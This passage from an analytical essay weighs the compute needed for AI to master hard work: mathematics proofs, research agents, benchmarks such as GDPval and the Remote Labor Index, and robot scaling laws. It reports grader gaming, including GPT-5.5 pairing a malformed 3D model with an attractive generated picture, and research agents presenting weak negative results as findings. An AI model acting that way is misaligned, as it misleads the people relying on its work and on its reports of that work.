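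Even this effort was small next to a training run. If the model uses a trillion parameters for each token (OpenAI has not published the number), then writing 130 billion tokens takes

2 × 10^12 × 1.3 × 10^11 ≈ 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP

or about 0.5% of the largest training run at the start of 2025. The text the agents read would add to this, perhaps several times over. A developer can afford that once for a famous problem, though not for every question a working scientist asks.

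The model, which OpenAI began training only on 28 August, succeeded on some of Bloom's conjectures where repeated attempts with Astra had failed. So better training apparently helped with harder tasks in the tail than more inference did. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used or what it changed in the data and methods, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from compute.

### What checking has found

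Only 127 of the 372 main results, about a third, came with Lean proofs at release, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the share had risen to about 42% by late November.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Sutherland expects most of the papers to be right or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions contain errors,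 possibly serious ones.

A Lean proof can also leave questions open. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen believes the code does prove the result, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Outsiders cannot check the company's latest Millennium claim, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI announced the proof on 26 October and that a committee of five physicists is keeping it private until they are convinced it is correct.

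### Successes without failures

The mathematician Terence Tao has noted that AI companies announce their successes but not their failures. OpenAI's October release is better than most in this respect because the company disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems. The 372 groups of results would imply a success rate of about 9%. But OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, and it has not named the problems the model failed to solve. Without that list, nobody can tell whether the unsolved problems were harder than the solved ones or were similar and went unsolved by chance.

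The origin of the problems is also uncertain. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had thought of them. If a model writes many questions and answers the easiest, a 9% success rate is weak evidence of how well it can solve the problems mathematicians care about. But if the model did write these questions, that would be evidence that a model can come up with worthwhile ones.

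Bloom's list avoids most of this bias because he chose the problems before anyone had solved them. A quarter had solutions within about three months. That count covers everyone's attempts, so it is not one model's success rate, but it shows that selective examples don't fully explain the progress.

Selection distorts claims about other research too. In 2025 an AI system, AI Scientist-v2, wrote a paper that scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop of a machine-learning conference. Its developers disclosed that they had submitted three papers. A developer who submitted thirty and mentioned only the one that passed could make a poor system look good, especially because reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

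### Research without a formal check

Most science has no automatic check as reliable as Lean. In 2023, DeepMind's GNoME system predicted that about 380,000 new crystals would be stable, and a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, the A-Lab, reported making 41 of 58 targeted new compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's evidence in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were less neatly arranged than predicted. The A-Lab did check its results automatically, but the software it used to interpret X-ray measurements was unreliable.

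The AI's contribution to a sound result can also be disputed. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A Copenhagen group then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). An academic similarly suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work for the Navier–Stokes result, but OpenAI denies this. If a model starts from someone else's unpublished idea, the compute it uses understates the compute needed to make the discovery from scratch.

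In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) designed a test that avoids some of these problems. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

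The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed much the same directions as the human researchers, but they tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, got negative results, and presented them as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, and saw nearly all the same failures.

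More inference compute would probably not have fixed these papers, because both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never accepted one and raised many of the criticisms that the authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, mediocre papers are common in AI research, so it is striking that both attempts fell so far short.

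### Proof, experiment and choice of question

Finding a proof is no longer reliably the slow part of work on well-defined mathematical problems. Navier–Stokes took 88 hours to solve and another 17 to formalise and verify, whereas mathematicians may need years to understand the October papers. That understanding matters to the field, but an employer who only needs to know whether a statement is true can rely on the Lean check, as long as the formal statement matches the intended one.

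Experiments remain slow, and more compute does little to speed them up. At the A-Lab's rate of 58 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 300 years to try to make all 380,000 crystals that GNoME predicted. Better predictions could shorten the list, and more laboratories could share the work.

Choosing the question may be harder than answering it. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas than to prove them. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents already had their questions and proposed sensible ways to approach them. They failed at judging whether their evidence answered the question and at starting again when it did not.

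Nearly all paid research involves this kind of judgment, whereas few people earn a living by proving conjectures. The mathematical results therefore move only a small share of paid work out of the tail. But they weaken the idea that originality in itself requires vast compute, because a model found new proofs with a few hours of reasoning.

No one yet knows whether more training compute would also improve research judgment. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models. If the grades rise steadily with each generation of models, research judgment may be another threshold that larger training runs will reach. If agents keep stopping early with money left, developers may first need a way to train them on projects where only an expert can tell whether the result was worth having.

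## Tacit judgment and work that is hard to check

An experienced reviewer can often see that a paper's evidence is too weak before working out why. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of skill tacit knowledge, and argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can put into words. In one of his examples, a cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, along a curve that depends on speed and angle of lean. Few cyclists can state this rule, and learning it would not teach a beginner to ride.

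In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used this idea to explain which work computers had taken over. He noted that a conventional programmer has to specify every step a computer follows. Computers could do much of bookkeeping because it has explicit rules. Nobody can write complete rules for recognising a bird from a glimpse or composing a persuasive paragraph, so people kept that work even as computers became much faster.

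Neural networks can learn from examples instead of written rules. A developer can show one a million labelled photographs of birds and adjust its parameters until its answers match the labels. Language models learned to write persuasive paragraphs in a similar way. But training needs either a record of good responses or some way to score the model's own attempts, and much professional judgment provides neither. A hospital may see a rare complication twice in a decade. The remark that settled a negotiation may never have been recorded, and shareholders can argue for years about whether a merger was a mistake.

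### Whether the missing input is a verifier

A verifier is any quick and reliable way to check whether an output is correct. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan suggests that AI may be worse at legal reasoning than at chess because law lacks a verifier. A model could write millions of legal arguments, but nobody could tell it quickly and accurately which ones were good. Court rulings are a poor substitute because they arrive late and depend on the facts and the judge as well as the argument. Narayanan also suggests that AI in medicine may be limited by how much anyone knows about the subject. He does not test either explanation.

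Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a broader claim. They argue that what decides whether AI takes over a task is whether people can measure the result, regardless of how much skill or prestige the task carries. Compute and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating work, while the cost of verifying it depends on scarce human time. They divide work accordingly:

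| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Narayanan is concerned with feedback during training, without which a model may never learn the task. Catalini and colleagues are mostly concerned with checking a finished system's work. A lack of such checks does not make the task harder for AI and may not prevent automation. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use unverified agents anyway, because they keep the gains while others share the risk. Employers also pay people for work they cannot check, relying on qualifications, reputation and the threat of a lawsuit.

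Their theory is hard to test because measurability can change. If AI succeeds at a task that everyone considered unmeasurable, a defender can reply that someone must have found a way to measure it.

In writing, the effect of lacking a verifier is hard to separate from other obstacles to automation. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write one of his past articles from the same data. After about forty comments over two rounds, he still preferred to start again. He expected AI to be able to write such an article about a year after it could build the web interface for a complex economic model, although he found the article easier. One reason he gave is that people can't easily say what makes writing good, so developers struggle to measure improvement. But the model also knew too little about his preferences, and developers have more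 reason to improve AI at software, since by his figures US software engineers earn about nine times as much in total as writers.

Epoch later extended the experiment to more of its staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models scored 65% on average against Epoch's marking criteria. This suggests that models can meet many of the requirements of work with no exact answer, although a report that meets two-thirds of the criteria may still be unusable.

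### Training without exact answers

Developers have trained models on human preferences for years. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to compare pairs of summaries of online posts. They trained a grading model to predict which summary people would prefer, then trained a second model to write summaries the grader scored highly. In this study, training on feedback improved the summaries more than making the model ten times larger did. The second model, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat human-written reference summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate such summaries beat them in 43%.

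But the same experiments show that size can make up for scarce feedback. Doubling the number of human comparisons raised the grader's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the grader's size raised it by about 1.8. To offset a tenfold shortage of comparisons, the grader would have to grow by a factor of

10^(1.1 ÷ 1.8) ≈ 4.1

If training compute rises with the square of model size, that takes about 17 times as much compute, or 1.2 OOMs. Making up for a thousandfold shortage would take 3.7 OOMs, nearly all of Davidson's best guess for the gap. This extrapolation goes far beyond the experiment, which involved tens of thousands of judgments about short texts. Still, scarce feedback could widen the compute gap in this way, except where nobody can give a reliable judgment.

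Models can also do the grading. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) had a language model mark answers to medical and scientific questions against a checklist for each question, then trained another model on the marks. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the trained model scored up to about 30% higher in relative terms than one trained on a single overall rating. However, HealthBench also relies on checklists and a model grader, so this is better evidence that models can learn to satisfy a checklist than that they give better advice. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried checklists on freelance work and found that a design could satisfy the listed criteria and still fall below professional standards.

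Training against a grader also rewards anything that fools it. Stiennon and colleagues found that if they trained for too long, the grader's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a similar weakness in a more recent grader, an AI agent that opened freelance projects and inspected them as a client would. Its developers adjusted it to match human judgments of earlier models, then tried it on two new ones:

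| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The grader ranked the models almost correctly, but training requires it to judge individual pieces of work. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model of a bathroom alongside an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator. To catch the substitution, a grader had to open the 3D model in the right software, and the Center for AI Safety thinks AI graders struggle with this for the same reason AI workers do. Catalini and colleagues also warn that an AI checking another AI's work can share its blind spots. If the problem is weak software skills, though, better models should also be better graders, and more training compute might improve both their work and their grading.

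### GDPval and the cost of checking

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, covering 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

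Claude Opus 4.1 did best at first, matching or beating the professional 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (Brand and Burnham 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people, and they gave models the full context. In a separate experiment, they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Some of the information it needed was still in the files, so the drop was partly due to a lack of ability, not just missing information.

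Two experts gave the same verdict on which work was better 71% of the time. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost a comparison, 23% of their ratings favored the model.

Checking also cost far more than the AI's work. A professional's version cost $361 on average and reviewing the model's version cost $86, while running GPT-5 cost about $0.76. GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons. If an employer tries it once and has a professional redo every failure, the average cost is

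0.76 + 86 + (1 − 0.39) × 361 ≈ $307

That saves only 15%. If GPT-5 never failed but still needed checking, the cost would be about $87, and making compute free would save less than a dollar more. This comparison overstates AI's disadvantage, because Patwardhan and colleagues did not count the cost of reviewing human work. But it illustrates Catalini and colleagues' point that verification can cost more than doing the work.

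### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, including product animations, floor plans and advertisements. The freelancers had spent 29 hours on each project on average and charged about $630. Human graders compared an AI's version of each project with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good.

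The best AI agent passed 2.5% of projects when the test appeared in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

Some of the progress came from giving agents more time, software and feedback. At first, they had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% with an improved setup, so much of the later rise probably came from better models.

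Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that graders agreed 94.4% of the time. That figure is less reassuring than it looks because nearly every project failed at first. If two graders each passed a random 2.5% of projects, they would agree on

0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95%

Agreement on a model that passes about 40% of projects would be much better evidence that graders share a standard.

### One model, two very different scores

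GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks but completed only 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. It used a higher reasoning setting on GDPval, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

Project length doesn't explain the low success rate on freelance projects either. These projects took about four times as long as GDPval tasks. If each seven-hour block of freelance work had a 71% chance of success, about 24% of the projects would have succeeded, nearly ten times the actual share. In the July results, models also did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

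The kind of work matters more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and AI models usually deliver text or office documents. The Remote Labor Index is weighted towards images, video, audio and 3D models, partly because its developers needed results that graders could inspect in a web browser. The early failures were in basic production more than in subtle judgment. Scale Labs reports that 46% involved poor-quality, sometimes childlike work and 36% involved incomplete deliverables.

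The standards differ as well. A GDPval expert chooses the better of two documents, which may still be flawed. In the Remote Labor Index, the AI's version must also be good enough for a client to accept, and a client could reject an otherwise good set of plans over one misplaced wall.

Both tests leave out much of the work that is hardest to check. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and projects that require talking to the client. The rapid rise in scores is therefore weak evidence about work whose results come late or are disputed. But it shows that models can improve quickly at work that no program can reliably grade. Mertens and colleagues also found steady progress on tasks that mostly have no single right answer.

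### Choosing whom to promote

A manager choosing one of two engineers to lead a team may know that one rescued a colleague's failing project and that the other is thinking of leaving. If neither fact is in the company's records, an AI that sees only those records may choose badly, however much compute went into training it. The company could test whether missing information is the obstacle by giving another experienced manager only the same records. If that manager did no better than the AI, a larger model would probably not help much.

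The company also gets little feedback on its choice. It may need two years to judge the new leader, and it never sees how the other engineer would have done. Suppose managers pick the better candidate 60% of the time and an AI does so 65% of the time. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,500 decisions by each, even if the company could always learn which candidate was better. A manager who makes three such decisions a year would need 500 years. A very large employer could collect them sooner, and could choose at random between closely matched candidates to learn about those it would otherwise pass over. Collecting this data would take time and the staff's consent, but little compute.

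If the AI had the manager's information and a good record of past outcomes but still chose badly, it would lack ability. It might fail to notice that one engineer's excellent reviews came from an unusually easy project. Researchers could give the same files to models of several sizes. If the larger models chose better, compute would be at least part of what was missing.

AI has to perform only as well as a competent professional, and that standard may be low. If experienced managers do only slightly better than chance at deciding whom to promote, AI may already be as good as they are without anyone being able to show it. Promotion decisions could then look like one of the last tasks AI will master, even though they need no more compute than work that looks much easier.

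## Dexterous physical skill: more compute or more data

Much manual skill is also tacit. A plumber may be unable to explain how hard to turn an old fitting without breaking it, but can check whether the joint leaks, so the result is usually easier to judge than a promotion. Robots lack a record of the movements to learn from. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) points out that in robotics, a record of what a robot saw, did and caused does not exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator.

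Dexterous work therefore widens the compute gap only if larger training runs can make up for this data shortage, or if robots would need far more compute even with plenty of data.

### How a robot learns a task

In robotics, a policy is the program that controls the robot. It takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and usually an instruction, and outputs the next movements. The most common way to train one is imitation. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and developers adjust the policy until its movements match the person's in the same situations.

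Many developers start from a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text on the web what a mug is and what "put it on the top shelf" means. In *Mind to Hand* (2025), for example, the Astribot Team started with a 7-billion-parameter model and trained it on more images and text about planning and space, then on recordings from many kinds of robot, and then on recordings from its own two-armed robot. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to make the model's reasoning and movements consistent with each other. Other developers train from scratch on physical data, or build a world model, which predicts what the cameras will see after each possible movement, and use it to search for movements that lead to the goal.

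A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as developers add data, parameters or compute. With *D* examples and *N* parameters, a common form is

error = *E* + (*A* ÷ *D*)^α + (*B* ÷ *N*)^β

where *A*, *B* and *E* are constants and larger exponents mean faster improvement. If the data stay fixed, a larger model can shrink only the last term, so the error levels off at *E* + (*A* ÷ *D*)^α. An error that stops falling as compute rises therefore points to a limit other than compute.

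### Exponents from 327 papers

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for experiments that measured how often robots succeeded with different amounts of data, parameters or compute, and fitted a separate curve to each experiment. The last column below follows from the mean exponents, assuming the failure rate can fall to zero.

| What the experiment varied | Experiments | Mean exponent | Increase needed for a tenfold cut in failures |
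|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 131 | 0.276 | 3.6 OOMs |
| Model size | 34 | 0.246 | 4.1 OOMs |
| Training compute | 24 | 0.141 | 7.1 OOMs |

The last row is only weak support for the long-tail argument, although 7 OOMs is near the top of Davidson's range for the whole gap. All 24 compute experiments come from one paper, which added compute by making more passes through the same demonstrations, and 20 of them only adapted an existing model. We can infer little from them about what a larger model with fresh data could do.

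Sartor and Thompson also conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models, whose compute exponent is about 0.05. That comparison is doubtful because the language figure measures errors in predicting words and the robot figure measures failed tasks.

The data experiments are more informative. Failures fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, with a mean exponent of 0.389 for tasks and objects the robot had seen in training and 0.155 for new ones. A tenfold cut in failures therefore takes 2.6 orders of magnitude more demonstrations in familiar conditions and 6.5 in unfamiliar ones. Plumbing is closer to the unfamiliar case, because plumbers rarely work in the same kitchen twice.

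Robots seem to need less additional data when that data is more varied. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that adding new objects and environments helped far more than adding demonstrations in the same setting. Sartor and Thompson report the study's exponents as 0.446 to 0.844. At those values, halving the error takes 2.3 to 4.7 times as many objects or environments, compared with about 12 times as many demonstrations at the average exponent in the table. The comparison is rough, because Lin and colleagues ran only six such experiments, each on a policy for a single task. If it holds, though, robots need recordings from more environments, such as kitchens, and a larger training run can't supply them.

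None of these curves reaches the reliability that paid work requires. The typical experiment covered only a tenfold range of data, and the best success rate per experiment averaged 67% across experiments.

### Tolerances of a few millimetres

Xu and colleagues measured how much data a robot needs as a task gets more exact. They trained more than 100 policies in a simulator, on tasks that included pushing a square peg into a hole. For a given success rate, the number of demonstrations *N* followed

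ln *N* = *m* ÷ (*P* − *c*) + *n*

where *P* is the clearance between peg and hole, *c* is the finest clearance the system can manage, and *m* and *n* are constants. For the peg, *c* was 2.35 mm. At a 50% success rate, the formula implies that tightening the clearance from 10 mm to 5 mm takes about 8 times as many demonstrations. Tightening it again to 3 mm, which is outside the range they tested, would take about 20,000 times more. Below 2.35 mm, no number would be enough.

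But that limit moved when they changed the rest of the system:

| System | Finest clearance |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.35 mm |
| Without the camera on the robot's wrist | 3.85 mm |
| With clearer demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| With less variation in the objects and their positions | 1.00 mm |

The original demonstrator made small corrections at the edge of the hole and nearly always succeeded, but the policy had trouble learning from the corrections. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a demonstrator that pushed the peg straight in and failed about half the time, and kept only the successes. The policy trained on these clearer demonstrations was more precise, without a larger model or an extra sensor.

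Model size mattered in another task, in which the robot had to roll a ball to a target. Success improved steadily with more demonstrations when the network was larger, but stayed low and did not improve predictably when it was small. So when a model is too small, a shortage of compute can look like a shortage of useful data.

These results come entirely from simulation, where parts don't wear out and cameras don't get dirty. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that tests policies in simulation and on real robots, also treats insertion as especially sensitive to small errors in movement.

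### Prediction error and training FLOP

The most direct evidence on compute is a set of world models from Meta. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on public recordings from 12 kinds of robot. The recordings included about 6,700 hours of robot actions, and training compute ranged from 2 × 10^19 to 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In a simulated kitchen, new abilities appeared as compute increased:

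| Ability | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|
| Moving the robot's hand to a position | 10^20 FLOP |
| Moving it while holding an object | 3 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Reaching around an obstacle | 10^21 FLOP |
| Pushing an object towards a target | 10^22 FLOP |

This supports the claim that tasks differ by orders of magnitude in the compute they need. The easiest and hardest of these four tasks are two orders of magnitude apart, and all four are much simpler than fitting a tap.

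However, compute was also running out of room to help. Zholus and colleagues fitted

error = *E* + *A* × *C*^(α − γ ln *C*)

to the smaller models, where *C* is training compute, and the curve predicted the errors of the larger ones well. On recordings from a real robot, the fitted floor *E* is 0.218, and the curve puts the error at 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP within about 3% of it. Another tenfold increase in compute could therefore remove very little of the remaining error. Zholus and colleagues conclude that the models are close to saturation with their current data and training method.

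The training method matters as well as the data. Training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, partly on sharper images, lowered the floor without any new recordings. On a real robot arm, the largest model did better than one half its size, but neither was close to a competent worker. The largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted it in 50%, and picked it up and placed it correctly in 27%, compared with 60%, 30% and 21% for the smaller model.

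### Generalist's claims

The robotics company Generalist AI says it has removed the data shortage. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) reports training on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects, with 10,000 more added each week. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Citing Moravec's paradox, the company suggests that physical skill may need more compute to get started than abstract reasoning does.

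A threshold between 1 and 6 billion parameters is weak support for the idea that dexterity needs more compute than language. Many language models have more than 100 billion parameters, so the result shows only that very small models are inadequate.

In April 2026 the company announced GEN-1, which it trained on half a million hours of recordings from people wearing sensors. It then gave the model about one hour of robot data for each new task. Generalist AI gives an average success rate of 99%, against 64% for GEN-0. These averages match the three tasks for which it published separate figures:

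| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

If the figures are right, pretraining on human movement carries over to robots, and a task that looked hard to learn from scratch needs little extra data. But GEN-1 also had more compute, better algorithms and reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not separate their effects. A 99% success rate may also be too low for some work. At GEN-1's pace of one phone every 15.5 seconds, a robot would pack about 1,860 phones in an eight-hour shift, and someone would have to fix about 19 failures. The company acknowledges that some tasks need higher reliability and that others it tried did not reach 99%.

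Generalist AI's newest model needs even less instruction. After a single demonstration, with no further training, it succeeded 59% of the time on ten short tasks, according to *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026). A few training steps on five minutes of data per task raised the success rate to 83%.

Generalist chose the tasks, ran the tests and compared GEN-1 mainly with its own earlier model. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) repeats the figures as the company's claims and cites no outside test. The figures are best treated as a sign of what may be possible until someone else tests the same models on tasks the company did not pick.

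### Robots and language models compared

Robot models use little training compute by the standards of the wider field. A common estimate of training compute is 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the 407 billion tokens in *Mind to Hand* took

6 × 7 × 10^9 × 4.07 × 10^11 ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP

The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 3,000 times as much as the other robot run and about 500 times as much as the largest RoboJEPA run. Both robot figures leave out the compute used to train the pretrained models that the runs started from, so the true differences are smaller.

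With today's public recordings, compute is probably not the main limit. Meta can afford far more than 10^23 FLOP, but its models had almost stopped benefiting from more compute. Compute could still become the limit with more recordings, because a larger dataset can keep a larger model improving. Developers often increase model size and data together, in which case useful compute grows with the square of the data. Half a million hours is about 75 times what RoboJEPA had, so training on it could use about 5,600 times as much compute, or 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the largest training run at the start of 2025.

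The estimate assumes that an hour of one company's data is as useful as an hour of another's. Still, it shows how a shortage of data can hide a need for more compute. Robot models may be small today because there is too little data for larger ones to learn from, and the compute they require could rise by several orders of magnitude once there is more. We don't know how much of that increase a robot would need to match a competent plumber's skill.

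### Turning compute into experience

A robot that a person steers can produce at most 24 hours of data a day. A simulator has no such limit, because developers can run thousands of copies at once and add more by buying chips. With simulation, a shortage of data could therefore become a need for more compute, as the long-tail argument requires.

At Sartor and Thompson's average exponent, cutting failures tenfold takes 3.6 OOMs more demonstrations. If a simulator supplied them all, the compute needed to generate and learn from them would rise by at least 3.6 OOMs, nearly as much as Davidson's best guess for the whole gap. If the model had to grow in proportion to the data, training compute would rise by 7.2 OOMs.

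As with simulated traffic, this works only where the simulator is accurate. *RoboDojo* notes that simulators cannot fully reproduce contact between objects, errors in a robot's motors or noise in its sensors. A simulated robot can practise turning a rusted nut a billion times, but if the model of rust is wrong, what it learns may not work on a real nut.

Recordings of people can also ease the shortage, and making them takes labour instead of chips. Generalist is adding 10,000 hours a week to its collection. At that rate, going from half a million hours to 5 million would take almost nine years, although the company says the rate is rising. Half a million hours is about five times as long as an 18-year-old has been awake. People evidently learn to use their hands from much less data, as we would expect if Erdil is right that the brain has better algorithms. A better learning method might therefore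 reduce the need for both data and compute.

A policy can practise without a robot by trying out movements in a world model's predictions. But RoboJEPA learned from the same limited recordings as other robot models. It may combine what's in those recordings in new ways, but it can't be relied on to predict how a material behaves if no robot in them touched anything like it.

General-purpose models can do some of the work in manual tasks without learning to move. Nie and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to direct a robot by calling separate tools for grasping and movement, without changing the model's parameters. They report a 99.9% success rate on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and 92.4% on a version with altered conditions. Planning for manual work may therefore improve as models become more generally capable. But the tools handled contact and continuous control, the parts of dexterity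 that most need physical data.

### Hands, sensors and time to respond

A robot needs capable hardware even if its control policy is perfect. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats motors, contact sensors and the drift of worn hardware as engineering problems in their own right. The compute gap includes perception and control but not hardware, so only some of the obstacles to robot plumbers count towards it.

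| Obstacle | Part of the compute gap? |
|---|---|
| Choosing and correcting movements | Yes |
| Interpreting what the fingers feel | Yes |
| Building fingers that can feel and grip | No |
| Wear, breakdowns and the price of the robot | No |
| Responding in time | Partly |

Having a skilled person operate a robot remotely can show whether its hardware or its policy is the limit. If a plumber can fit a tap using the robot's cameras and grippers but the policy cannot, the hardware is good enough and the policy needs to improve. If the plumber fails, the cause is harder to identify, because remote controls add delay and often give the operator no sense of force. Generalist avoids some of these problems by recording people who work with handheld grippers. Any task they complete this way evidently does not require a five-fingered hand.

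Hardware can also change how much a policy has to learn. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, a robot with a wrist camera could make insertions that no number of demonstrations would have made possible without the camera. Touch sensors might do the same for work inside a wall, where a camera would have no view.

Durability affects whether automation pays. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and lasts 20,000 hours, which works out to $5 an hour. If its hands cost $10,000 to replace and wear out every 1,000 hours, they add another $10 an hour. With a better control policy, the robot might handle objects more gently, but most of the cost of the hands depends on materials and manufacturing. Expensive hands could therefore delay automation without widening the compute gap.

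Response time, however, does limit the model. A policy on board a robot must finish each decision before the situation changes, so

largest model = chip's FLOP per second ÷ (2 × tokens per decision × decisions per second)

because running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. If the chip performs 10^14 useful FLOP per second and each decision involves 500 tokens, a robot that makes 10 decisions a second can run a model with 10 billion parameters. At 100 decisions a second the limit is 1 billion, the size at which Generalist's models stopped improving.

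Planning several movements at once eases the limit. The model in *Mind to Hand* can output up to 1.33 seconds of movement at a time, which is enough for reaching towards a shelf but risky when a glass starts to slip. RoboJEPA's planning takes several seconds even when spread across multiple data-centre chips. Developers can let a large model plan slowly while a small one handles fast corrections, or they can train a small model for longer, which takes more compute to reach the same performance. Faster chips on the robot would reduce the extra compute needed.

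## What earlier waves of mechanization left to people

Machines took over cotton picking, which relies on hands and eyes, long after they took over the work before and after it. If this is the usual pattern, history supports the long-tail argument, because the tasks people still do at the end of a wave of mechanization are the hardest to mechanize. But employers may also leave a task to people because labour is cheap, the market is too small to pay for a machine, or the machine would disrupt the work around it.

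### Cotton

Farmers ploughed with animals for thousands of years before anyone built a machine that could pick cotton. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 mechanized the step after the harvest, separating the fibre from the seeds. An enslaved worker could clean about one pound of fibre a day by hand and the gin could clean 50, according to Time's *Cotton Sucker*. Picking remained manual for another century and a half, although Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* counts over 1,800 patents for cotton harvesters in the hundred years after 1850.

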